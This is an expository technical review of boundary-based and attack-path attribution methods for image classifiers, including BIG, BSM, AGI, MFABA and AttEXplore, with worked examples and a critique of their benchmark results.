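The gradient at the image can stand in for the boundary normal if it changes little on the way to the boundary. Proposition 1 in the paper makes this precise. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient at the image, $x'$ the nearest boundary point and $n$ the normal there. Suppose that for some numbers $\lambda$ and $\delta$

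$$\lVert g(z) - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert z - x \rVert \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \delta \text{ of } x$$

and that $x'$ also lies within distance $\delta$. Then

$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The proof takes one line because Wang and colleagues set $n = g(x')$, and the condition with $z = x'$ is then the conclusion. The substantive assumptions are all in the conditions. The gradient has to exist at $x'$, which rules out corners where two flat pieces of boundary meet. It also has to be normal to the boundary, which is not guaranteed when there are several class scores. Finally, $\lambda$ has to be small for the bound to be useful, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

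The bound can be too weak to be useful, as in the two-pixel example. The gradient jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ at the diagonal, a change of length 1.41, and the diagonal is 0.07 from the image, so $\lambda$ has to be at least 20. The nearest boundary point is 0.64 away, so the bound is at least 12.8. But two gradients of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound adds no information here. The proposition also doesn't strictly apply, because the nearest boundary point is a corner. The bound is informative only for networks whose gradients change slowly.

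### Two maps based on the boundary

For other networks, Wang and colleagues go to the boundary and calculate the gradient there. Their Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the nearest adversarial example $x'$:

$$\text{BSM}(x) = \nabla f_c(x')$$

A single flat piece of the boundary may not be enough to explain a prediction, since many pieces can lie close to an image. The second method, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), therefore applies Integrated Gradients to the same class score, with $x'$ as the baseline.

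The line from $x'$ to the image passes through several linear regions, and BIG weights the gradient of each region by the length of the line inside it. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does the same over a much longer line. Wang and colleagues argue that the longer line makes the saliency map reflect boundaries that have little to do with the image.

In the linear three-pixel example, with the score $3a + b - 2$, the nearest boundary point to $(1,1,1)$ is $(0.4, 0.8, 1)$. BSM gives $(3, 1, 0)$, the same as the plain gradient. BIG gives $(1.8, 0.2, 0)$, which adds up to the score of 2. Pixel $a$'s attribution is nine times $b$'s under BIG, rather than three times as under BSM, because BIG multiplies each weight by a displacement proportional to that weight.

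Finding the exact nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues run three adversarial attacks and keep the closest point with a different label:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps that make the predicted class less likely, and after each step pulls the image back to within a fixed distance of the original. They repeat it with larger and larger distances.
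- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change that is small and alters the label, by minimising both goals together.
- AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average distance was 0.548, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, would alter each by about 0.0014, roughly a third of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph.

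The distance found is only an upper limit on the true distance, and it can be much too large. On CIFAR-10, adding the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the average from 0.412 to 0.120. More seriously, on ImageNet the attacks found a different label for only 72.1% of the images with the standard network and 74.1% with the robust network used in the main test. For the remaining images, more than a quarter of the total, the program returned the last point of the PGD attack, which still had the original label. Their "boundary-based" maps therefore started from a point that had not reached the boundary.

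### One class score or the difference between two

BSM uses the gradient of one class score, but the normal to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is $\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j$. The gradient and the normal agree for a classifier with a single score. An ImageNet network has a thousand scores, and the gradient of one score at a boundary point is not necessarily perpendicular to the boundary.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a single class score can be changed arbitrarily without changing the network's decisions. Adding the same function to every class score adds that function's gradient to each score's gradient, but leaves the confidences and the decision boundary unchanged.

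We can see how this affects the boundary maps by splitting the three-pixel classifier into two scores, $3a + b - 2 + 5c$ for the class and $5c$ for its rival. The difference is still $3a + b - 2$, so every decision and the normal $(3, 1, 0)$ stay the same. BSM now gives $(3, 1, 5)$ and ranks $c$ first, even though $c$ cannot affect any decision. BIG still gives $(1.8, 0.2, 0)$, because it multiplies by the displacement and $c$ does not change on the way to the boundary. This multiplication removes the shared function's effect only for pixels whose displacement is zero. If the shared function is $5a$ instead of $5c$, BIG gives $(4.8, 0.2, 0)$.

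Trained networks also respond differently to the two gradients. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an earlier study on nine ImageNet networks, changing each brightness value by at most 0.003. Following the gradient of the class score mainly raised that score, while following the gradient of the difference between that score and the strongest rival's score raised the confidence and the accuracy.

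They also tested heatmaps on a network trained to recognise bird species, using photographs in which the second most likely species had a confidence above 0.1. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for this second species and blurred the rest. The second species' share of the top two species' combined confidence rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with a map based on its score, and to 0.759 with a map based on its confidence, which takes the other species into account. Two classes are tied at a boundary point, so the choice between score and confidence should matter there too.

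*DiffGradCAM* (2025) replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with its difference from the other scores, and a similar change would be a simple repair for BSM, which could subtract the gradient of the class on the other side of the boundary. Wang and colleagues tested the single-score maps and report no results for this version.

### The test on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues used 1,500 correctly classified photographs, each with a box that a person had drawn around the object and that covered less than 80% of the picture. They explained the predictions of a standard ResNet-50 and of a robust one. To make a network robust, developers attack the training images and train the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Here the training attacks could move an image by a distance of up to 3.0. Four measures compare each map with the box, and higher is better for all of them:

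- **Localisation** is the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions, divided by the area that the two cover together.
- **Energy game** is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- **Positive percentage** is the positive share of the attribution inside the box, counting negative values by their size.
- **Concentration** is higher when the attribution inside the box lies close to its own centre of mass.

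| Network | Measure | BIG | BSM | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Localisation | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Standard | Energy game | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Standard | Positive percentage | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Standard | Concentration | 4.35 | 3.88 | 3.92 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
| Robust | Localisation | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
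| Robust | Energy game | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Robust | Positive percentage | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Robust | Concentration | 5.03 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 4.37 |

BIG has the highest value in every row except the energy game on the standard network, where SmoothGrad is ahead by 0.01. BSM is no better than the plain gradient on the standard network. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that one piece of boundary is not enough.

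Part of BIG's lead comes from how the measures are calculated. A map with random signs has a positive percentage of 0.50. If the box covers half of the photograph, the same map scores 0.33 on localisation and 0.50 on the energy game. The plain gradient scored 0.33, 0.47 and 0.50 on the standard network, so it may have done no better than noise on these three measures. For the same photograph, a map that is positive everywhere would score 0.50 on localisation and 1 on positive percentage, although it does not locate the object. A method can therefore score higher on both measures just by producing fewer negative values.

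BIG tends to give pixels positive scores because of how it is built. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that at the nearest zero of a smooth function, the gradient has the same direction as the displacement to the image. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel therefore never gives a negative number. BIG uses gradients from the whole line, not just its end, but the line is short, so the scores should still tend to be positive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference point may account for some of BIG's high positive percentage and concentration, and suggest that a boundary point filters out noise better than a black image does.

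The energy game is the more informative comparison because it doesn't reward a map for being positive everywhere. On this measure, BIG has no advantage over SmoothGrad on the standard network. On the robust network it leads substantially, scoring 0.74 against 0.65 for Integrated Gradients.

The published version of the paper adds a fifth measure, the share of images in which the highlighted region and the box overlap by more than half. SmoothGrad scored higher than BIG on the standard network, while BIG scored highest on the robust one. Wang and colleagues object that SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the classifier, so its maps can be less faithful to the standard network. The objection is fair, but it also counts against the measure, because if a method can score well by explaining a different classifier, agreement with a box is poor evidence that a map is faithful.

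In the 2021 version, they list the boxes as a limitation because they found that many missed relevant objects or were too large to isolate the relevant features. They also advise considering maps based on a network's later layers, such as Grad-CAM, for locating objects, and using gradient methods to check whether a network has learned irrelevant features. But scoring maps against boxes penalizes those that reveal such features, as it would with the goldfinch's thistle.

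Another result casts doubt on how much the nearest boundary point contributes, and suggests that a nearby one may be enough. When Wang and colleagues used only PGD to search for the boundary of the robust network, the average distance to the points they found rose from 2.617 to 2.870. BIG's energy game score nevertheless rose from 0.74 to 0.76, and its positive percentage from 0.92 to 0.96. They suggest that PGD works particularly well on robust networks, but the points it found were farther away.

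The most direct evidence for BIG comes from a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributed a large share of the prediction to the white dog, while BIG attributed most of it to the black dog. When Wang and colleagues removed only the black dog, the label changed to "English foxhound", but when they removed only the white dog, it stayed the same. This test compares the saliency map with the network's behavior rather than with a person's idea of the object, but it uses only one photograph.

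### Why robust networks have clearer gradient maps

Researchers had already noticed that the gradient maps of robust networks outline objects more clearly. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that robust training makes the boundary smoother, so the gradient at the image comes closer to the normal at the boundary.

The distance between the plain gradient and BSM on ImageNet averaged 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for the robust one. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.96 to 1.23. The distance between Integrated Gradients and BIG on ImageNet fell from 17.07 to 0.69. But these distances also depend on the length of the gradients. Robust training that halved the length of every gradient without changing its direction would also halve these distances.

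Wang and colleagues give a better comparison in their conference slides, the cosine distance, which ignores length and is 0 for two vectors with the same direction. The distance between the gradient and BSM fell from 0.28 to 0.13 on ImageNet and from 0.44 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The directions become more similar, but on ImageNet the gap shrinks by about half, not by a factor of 20. Because BSM uses one class score, this comparison measures how far that score's gradient turns between the image and the boundary, which is not quite the same as how closely the gradient matches the true normal.

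They also prove that averaging a single-layer network's output over random noise limits how much its gradient can differ between the image and the boundary, and that this limit tightens as the noise increases. Heavy noise smooths the sharp bend of a ReLU into nearly a straight line, so its slope is almost the same everywhere. In an experiment with a ResNet-50 and 500 images, the distance between SmoothGrad at the image and SmoothGrad at an approximate boundary point also fell as they added more noise.

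The clearer maps also have explanations that do not involve the boundary. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradient of a single class score usually looks structured when it could take any form. They show that one can read the score as the logarithm of an estimate, up to a constant factor, of how common an image is within that class. The gradient then points towards more typical images of the class. Gradient maps improved when they trained networks to make this estimate more accurate and deteriorated when they made it less accurate. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) proposes that maps make more sense to people when they point along the surface formed by natural images, so that following them changes one realistic picture into another.

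These accounts can all be true at once, and the measurements by Wang and colleagues do not distinguish between them. On the standard network, images whose gradient was closer to BSM had better localisation and energy game scores, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. But a larger box raises both scores for any map, so object size could account for part of these correlations. The correlations with positive percentage and concentration were −0.19 and 0.07.

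The 2021 version concludes that on a robust network, methods that take little computation, such as Integrated Gradients, give effectively the same explanations as the boundary methods. The scores support this for the plain gradient and BSM, which are almost equal in all four robust rows of the table, but not for Integrated Gradients and BIG, which differ by 0.09 on the energy game and 0.27 on positive percentage.

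### Taking the baseline from the boundary

BIG uses a boundary point as its baseline because the point is close to the image and reflects the classifier's local behaviour. Another argument for this choice is that a baseline is supposed to be neutral. A classifier may assign a black image to a class with high confidence, even though the image looks neutral to a person.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) proposes measuring each pixel's contribution relative to the state of maximal uncertainty, where a two-class classifier's score is zero. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani et al., 2020) defines the neutral value as the threshold at which the person using the prediction changes their decision, such as the 10% risk at which a doctor orders a scan.

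Infinitely many inputs can produce the neutral value. To choose one for a single-layer network, Izzo and colleagues set every feature to the same percentile of its distribution in the data, or to the opposite percentile if its weight is negative, and vary the percentile until the output is neutral. Networks with more layers require many such baselines, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They tested the baselines by replacing the features ranked most important with their averages, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. The neutral baseline performed best on credit card data, but on synthetic data it did worse than both a zero baseline and baselines drawn from the data.

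Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, use the nearest boundary point as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They argue that a neutral input is one for which the network scores the classes equally, and so must lie on the decision boundary. Of the boundary points within the range of the training data, where the network has learned something, they choose the one closest to the image. The line from the image to that point cannot cross the boundary on the way. If the baseline is farther away, the line can cross it, and Integrated Gradients then mixes in gradients from another piece of boundary.

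Their search, for classifiers with two classes, works as follows:

1. Start from a training example and calculate its class confidence.
2. Choose a random training example from the class that currently has the lower confidence, and move towards it. The further the confidence is from 0.5, the longer the step.
3. Repeat until the confidence is 0.5, within a chosen precision. The steps can also shrink over time, to stop the search from going round in circles.
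4. Collect many boundary points in this way, and use the one closest to the input as the baseline.

A line between examples of opposite classes must cross the boundary, so a boundary point always exists. Morasso and colleagues also offer a proof that the search ends, but it shows only that each step has nonzero length until the search reaches the boundary. The steps could still shrink so quickly that the search stalls before reaching it.

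They tested the search on four synthetic datasets. For the two with only two inputs, the points it found matched the boundary calculated by an exact method. The largest dataset held 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 pixel values each, of which 53 carried information about the class. All the attributions were positive when the baseline was the closest boundary point, but some were negative when the baseline was random.

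Morasso and colleagues count the all-positive maps as a success, but Montavon and colleagues argue that the geometry alone makes the maps all-positive, whether or not the right pixels stand out. Morasso and colleagues compare the maps by eye and don't score how well they recover the 53 informative pixels. Bach and colleagues consider it unrealistic for many problems to expect every input to support the prediction, since a picture can contain evidence against its label. Morasso and colleagues do recommend looking at the accumulated gradients separately from the displacement, which recovers the direction in which each input pushes the prediction.

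The paper's main stated limitations are its synthetic data and its restriction to Integrated Gradients. Photographs would be harder to handle than synthetic data. Moving in a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch towards one of a canary superimposes the two birds, producing an image unlike most training data. The actual nearest boundary point is usually the goldfinch photograph with invisible noise added. Neither the superimposed birds nor the noisy goldfinch is an obvious example of a neutral image.

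### Whether a tie means absence of evidence

Two classes can tie because the evidence for both is strong, but the argument for a boundary baseline treats a tie as a lack of evidence. Suppose a two-class model gives goldfinch and canary scores of 12 each for one picture and 0 each for another. Its confidence in each class is 0.5 for both pictures, even though the first may show a bird with strong features of both species and the second may show nothing relevant.

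Bach and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues both compare the image with a point where the score is zero, but a zero score means something different in each method. For Bach and colleagues, a positive score means that the object is present and a negative score that it is absent, so a score of zero favors neither. For Montavon and colleagues, the score measures how much of the object is present, so zero means that it is absent. They illustrate this with a photograph in which a building has been blurred away and the trees and sky remain. A classifier would probably give this picture another label with some confidence, which puts it well beyond the decision boundary.

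A saliency map computed from a boundary baseline therefore shows only what tips the decision from canary to goldfinch. It may give little credit to the beak and feathers that the two birds share, even if the network could not recognise either bird without them. With a baseline that contains no bird, the map would include those features. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that predict physical quantities such as fluid flow, recommends reporting the baseline together with the attribution, because maps from different baselines address different questions and need not be correlated.

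Even for the narrower question, BIG can leave out an essential pixel. In the two-pixel example, the baseline is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the image is $(1, 0.9)$. On the line between them, $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ everywhere except at the baseline, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and BIG gives $(0.5, 0)$. The attributions add up to the score of 0.5, as completeness requires, but $x_2$ gets no credit even though it must fall by 0.4 for the image to reach the boundary.

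BSM does no better, because the boundary has a corner at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the gradient there is undefined. Writing the classifier as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5$ and using the usual software convention that a ReLU has zero slope at zero gives a BSM of $(0, 1)$, which credits only $x_2$. The displacement from the boundary to the image, $(0.5, 0.4)$, describes the classifier's dependence on both pixels better than either map. BIG misses this dependence because its straight line stays on one side of the diagonal, so the attribution depends on the path as well as the baseline.

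## Adding up gradients along an attack path to the boundary

In the two-pixel example, BIG gives $x_2$ no credit when it adds up gradients along the straight line from the boundary point $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the image $(1, 0.9)$. An adversarial attack reaches the same boundary point by following the gradient, so it darkens $x_1$ alone until the two pixels are equal, and then has to darken both. Several methods add up the gradients along this kind of path instead.

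The formula for Integrated Gradients works for any path. If $\gamma(t)$ runs from a baseline $x'$ at $t=0$ to the image $x$ at $t=1$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel $i$ as

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ whatever the path, so completeness cannot help anyone choose between paths.

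On the attack's route, the score first falls by 0.1 while $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.9, and $x_1$ gets all the credit. The score then falls by another 0.4 while both pixels drop from 0.9 to 0.5. The gradient is undefined where the pixels are equal, but an attack with small steps zigzags across the diagonal, always darkening the brighter pixel, so it makes sense to split the 0.4 evenly. The attributions are then $(0.3, 0.2)$. The straight line between the same two endpoints gives $(0.5, 0)$, which also adds up to 0.5.

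### Adversarial Gradient Integration

*Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (2021) introduced the first of these methods, AGI. Pan, Li and Zhu developed it because they objected to both the baseline and the straight-line path in Integrated Gradients. A black baseline image is an arbitrary choice, and in one of their examples it produced an attribution map that missed the body of an elephant standing in shadow. They argue that an adversarial example at least has a clear definition once the classifier is given.

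Pan and colleagues object to the straight line between two images because it is the shortest path in pixel space, whereas the network separates classes in the feature space of its last hidden layer. They want a path that is straight in that feature space. Because the final layer is linear, the gradient of a class score with respect to the features is the same everywhere, so following it traces a straight line through feature space. They conclude that following the gradient in pixel space traces the same line.

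That conclusion does not hold in general. Let $w$ be the gradient with respect to the features and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation gives the pixel step $J^\top w$, which moves the features by about $JJ^\top w$. This movement has the same direction as $w$ only in special cases. The path follows the network's gradients, but it is usually curved in feature space too.

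AGI attacks the image towards one false class $i$ at a time. With $p_t$ for the confidence in the predicted class and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the step and the attribution are

$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla p_i(x_j)\big), \qquad \text{AGI}^{(i)} = -\sum_j \nabla p_t(x_j) \odot (x_{j+1} - x_j)$$

The attack stops when the label becomes $i$ or after a maximum number of steps. Using only the sign of the gradient helps the attack get past local peaks, but it also changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient. Pan and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each step moves a photograph with 150,528 values a distance of about 19. Wang and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary of a standard ResNet-50 was 0.548, so AGI's first step may land far beyond the nearest boundary point.

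The final map is the sum over 20 randomly chosen false classes. Pan and colleagues justify this by noting that all confidences add up to 1, so the gradient of $p_t$ equals minus the sum of the other confidences' gradients. Explaining why a network chose "koala" would then be the same as explaining why it rejected every other class. The identity holds at any single image, but it does not carry over to the sum of the maps because each attack visits different images. Pan and colleagues present the extension to the sum as an assumption.

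The map for a single false class can be informative. For a photograph of a koala in a tree, the map against "toilet tissue" highlighted only the koala, while the map against "polecat" also highlighted part of the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because polecats don't live in trees.

They claim that AGI satisfies three axioms: completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for a pixel if it is the only difference between the image and the baseline and their outputs differ. Implementation invariance requires the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. The integral along the path satisfies all three, but the program's sum can violate completeness by a wide margin. In the two-pixel example, the program multiplies each step by the gradient at the start of the step. During the zigzag, a step that begins with $x_1$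 as the brighter pixel therefore counts in full, even if $x_1$ soon falls below $x_2$ and the score stops falling. The attributions are about $(0.5, 0.4)$, which add up to 0.9 although the score fell by only 0.5. Smaller steps don't help, because the zigzag shrinks along with them.

Pan and colleagues tested AGI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks. They also explained a third, VGG19, but judged those maps by eye.

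| Method | Inception-v3, insertion | Inception-v3, deletion | ResNet-152, insertion | ResNet-152, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| AGI, 1 false class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 10 false classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 false classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

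With 20 classes, AGI has the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores. Pan and colleagues discount the deletion scores because removing a few pixels can act as an adversarial attack, which makes very low values hard to interpret. With a single false class, AGI does no better than the plain gradient on insertion for either network. Much of its success therefore comes from adding up many attacks.

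One image took about 15 seconds on a GTX 1080 graphics card, or less than a second with the attacks running in parallel.

### MFABA

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, made the attack cheaper by dropping the target class. A targeted attack may cross the regions of several other classes before it arrives, and those boundaries have little to do with the prediction. MFABA increases the loss $L$, which rises as confidence in the predicted class falls, and stops as soon as the label changes:

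$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \eta\, s\big(\nabla L(x_j)\big)$$

In the "smooth" version, $s$ takes the sign of each slope, so a pixel with a slope of 0.01 moves as far as one with a slope of 0.71. In the "sharp" version, $s$ divides the gradient by its length, so each pixel moves in proportion to its slope.

The attribution uses the average of the gradients at the two ends of each step:

$$\text{MFABA}_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L(x_j)}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial L(x_{j+1})}{\partial x_i}\right)(x_{j+1,i} - x_{j,i})$$

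Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order Taylor expansion, using the difference between neighbouring gradients to approximate the curvature. The attack has already calculated both gradients, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. In the two-pixel example, it credits each zigzag step with half its length and gives $(0.3, 0.2)$, which sums to the correct total of 0.5. With the correction, the reported error in the total fell from 0.26 to 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.021 to 0.012 on ImageNet. MFABA thus comes close to completeness, and Zhu and colleagues claim that it also satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance.

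They attribute the confidence rather than the class score because a class's score can rise even when the label moves away from that class. This matters for any method that crosses the boundary. Suppose an attack changes the scores of three classes from $(0.4, 0.5, 0.55)$ to $(0.5, 0.65, 0.6)$. The label moves from the third class to the second, but the third class's score rises, so an attribution of that score would have the wrong sign. The third class's confidence falls from 0.356 to 0.338.

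The attack usually needs 3 to 10 steps. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, MFABA explained 51.6 images a second, compared with 6.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.37 for BIG and 0.28 for AGI. Each method used the largest batch that fit on the graphics card, which favours MFABA because it uses less memory. Even so, a single short attack is bound to be much faster than 20 targeted ones.

### AttEXplore

An attack on one network may exploit a quirk of that network's boundary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AttEXplore*, therefore borrowed from transferable attacks, which try to fool networks other than the one that they were built on. At each step, their method makes $N$ altered copies of the current image. It adds noise to the image, breaks it down into light and dark patterns of different frequencies, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number, and turns the result back into a picture.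 It then averages the gradients at the copies $\tilde{x}_{t,k}$:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla L(\tilde{x}_{t,k}), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\text{sign}(\bar{g}_t), \qquad A = \sum_t \bar{g}_t \odot (x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

They describe this as exploring the network's parameters. In a linear model with weights $(1, 2)$ and input $(3, 4)$, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 11 to 8, and so does setting the first weight to zero. Changing the image can therefore have the same effect as changing the network. This equivalence is exact for a linear model, but in a deep network, setting an input to zero matches only a change to the first layer's weights. It is also debatable whether an explanation of one network should smooth away that network's quirks.

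Substituting the step into the sum gives $A = \eta\sum_t |\bar{g}_t|$. Every attribution is zero or positive, so the map cannot show evidence against the prediction. The attributions also fail completeness, because the gradients come from the altered copies, not from the images on the path. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that AttEXplore satisfies sensitivity, but the proof uses the gradient at the unaltered image, so it applies to a different formula. AttEXplore still satisfies implementation invariance if both networks receive the same random copies.

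With 20 copies and 10 steps, AttEXplore explained 47.3 images a second, compared with 19.7 for Integrated Gradients, 3.4 for BIG and 0.88 for AGI.

### Comparing the scores

The MFABA and AttEXplore papers report insertion and deletion scores for the same three networks. Each cell lists the insertion score first and the deletion score second. The 2024 test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Test | Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
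|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Plain gradient | 0.279 / 0.045 | 0.144 / 0.039 | 0.102 / 0.030 |
| 2023 | BIG | 0.484 / 0.056 | 0.291 / 0.049 | 0.227 / 0.039 |
| 2023 | AGI | 0.463 / 0.059 | 0.370 / 0.038 | 0.291 / 0.032 |
| 2023 | MFABA, sharp | 0.541 / 0.063 | 0.324 / 0.057 | 0.286 / 0.041 |
| 2024 | Plain gradient | 0.397 / 0.042 | 0.256 / 0.048 | 0.209 / 0.032 |
| 2024 | SmoothGrad | 0.301 / 0.023 | 0.236 / 0.020 | 0.142 / 0.015 |
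| 2024 | BIG | 0.356 / 0.038 | 0.227 / 0.042 | 0.176 / 0.030 |
| 2024 | AGI | 0.424 / 0.044 | 0.380 / 0.047 | 0.259 / 0.032 |
| 2024 | AttEXplore | 0.473 / 0.030 | 0.420 / 0.029 | 0.319 / 0.023 |

MFABA has the best insertion score only on Inception-v3, and its deletion scores are the worst in its test on all three networks. AttEXplore beats AGI on both scores on every network, but SmoothGrad has better deletion scores. On the transformer ViT-B/16, for example, AttEXplore scored 0.470 on insertion and 0.062 on deletion, while SmoothGrad scored 0.428 and 0.035.

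The two tests agree poorly. BIG clearly beats the plain gradient on every network in the 2023 test but loses to it on every network in the 2024 test, although several researchers worked on both papers. A small lead in either test is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Results for AttEXplore with different numbers of steps suggest that much of its lead does not come from following a path. With a single step there is no path, and the map is the absolute value of the averaged gradient at the original image. On ResNet-50, this version scored 0.347 on insertion, compared with 0.256 for the plain gradient and 0.402 for the version with ten steps. More than half of the improvement therefore came before the image had moved. The rest may not be due to the path either, since each further step also adds 20 new gradients to the average.

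### The dispute over paths and symmetry

Wang and colleagues, who developed BIG, object that the path of a PGD attack is usually "extremely non-linear" and need not end near the closest boundary point. They also argue that AGI breaks the symmetry axiom. Under this axiom, if swapping two pixels never changes the function's output, and the two pixels match in the image and also match in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

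Their example is the function $\min(x, y)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and image $(1, 1)$. If a path raises $x$ first and then $y$, the function stays at 0 while $x$ rises and increases only with $y$, so $y$ gets all the credit. The straight line gives $x$ and $y$ equal credit, which must be a half each because completeness requires the total to be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues' disputed uniqueness theorem for the straight line depends on the symmetry axiom.

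However, an attack would not normally take the path in this example. The theorem is about paths fixed in advance, but an attack's path depends on the classifier. If two pixels play the same role for all the classes involved and start out equal, a smooth classifier has equal slopes for both, so the attack moves them by equal amounts and they receive equal credit. Symmetry can still fail if the attack starts from a random point, or at a crease such as $x_1 = x_2$ in the two-pixel example, where the software has to use the slope from one side. The axiom does not apply to the image $(1, 0.9)$, because its pixels are not equal.

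Attack paths more clearly violate linearity, another axiom behind Integrated Gradients. Linearity requires the attributions for the sum of two networks to equal the sum of their separate attributions. Adding a second network changes the gradients and therefore the attack path, so this equality no longer holds.

On the energy game, AGI scored 0.48 for the standard network and 0.64 for the robust one, below BIG's 0.54 and 0.74. AGI had the higher insertion score in five of the six comparisons in the table above. Neither result shows which path is better, because the two methods also use different boundary points and different numbers of attacks.

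In the MFABA paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that the straight line from a boundary point to the image can pass through images on which the loss is no higher than on the original, and that these images distort the map. Their evidence is a set of heatmaps that look cleaner without such images.

Both camps start from an adversarial example, but papers disagree about whether it is a suitable baseline. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) argues that adversarial examples remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline, since the network defines them. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) counts them among the baselines whose meaning is unclear. A baseline is supposed to show the absence of a feature, and the images on the path should lie between its absence and its presence. An adversarial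 image of a goldfinch still shows the bird's yellow breast, so it doesn't represent the absence of that feature. The network does narrow down the choice of baseline, but the adversarial example also depends on the attack's step size and target.

Akhtar and Jalwana also point out a limit of both straight and curved paths. Srinivas and Fleuret had proved that, for piecewise linear networks in general, no map can both be complete and depend only on the weights the network uses around the image. A path that crosses several linear regions mixes their weights. In one of Akhtar and Jalwana's examples, the first input has four times the weight of the second at the image, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the second more credit.

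### Separating the baseline from the path

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) asked whether the choice of baseline or the choice of path makes the difference. They studied newer methods that use image generators, which turn random noise into a photograph step by step. Running such a generator backwards from a photograph produces a noise image, which serves as the baseline, and a curved path between that image and the photograph. Like AGI, these methods replace the black image and the straight line at the same time.

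Kavak and Wachinger write every path as a straight line plus a deviation $\xi_t$ that is zero at both ends:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t$$

The baseline determines the total, $f(x) - f(x')$. Deviating from the straight line only moves credit between pixels, so the changes add up to zero. In the two-pixel example, replacing the straight line with the attack's route moves 0.2 from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The path matters only because pixels interact. If the score were a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, the path would make no difference. For the product $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the straight line gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, while raising $x_1$ first gives $(0, 1)$.

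The shape of the path also limits which pixels can receive credit:

- A straight line gives nothing to a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the image.
- The same is true if each pixel moves steadily from its baseline value to its image value at its own pace, as when a method deletes pixels one after another.
- On an unrestricted curve, a pixel can move away and come back, and earn credit although it ends where it began.

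An attack on a photograph can produce the third kind of path, because its signed steps may darken a pixel and later brighten it. In the two-pixel example, both pixels only get darker, so the attack's path is of the second kind.

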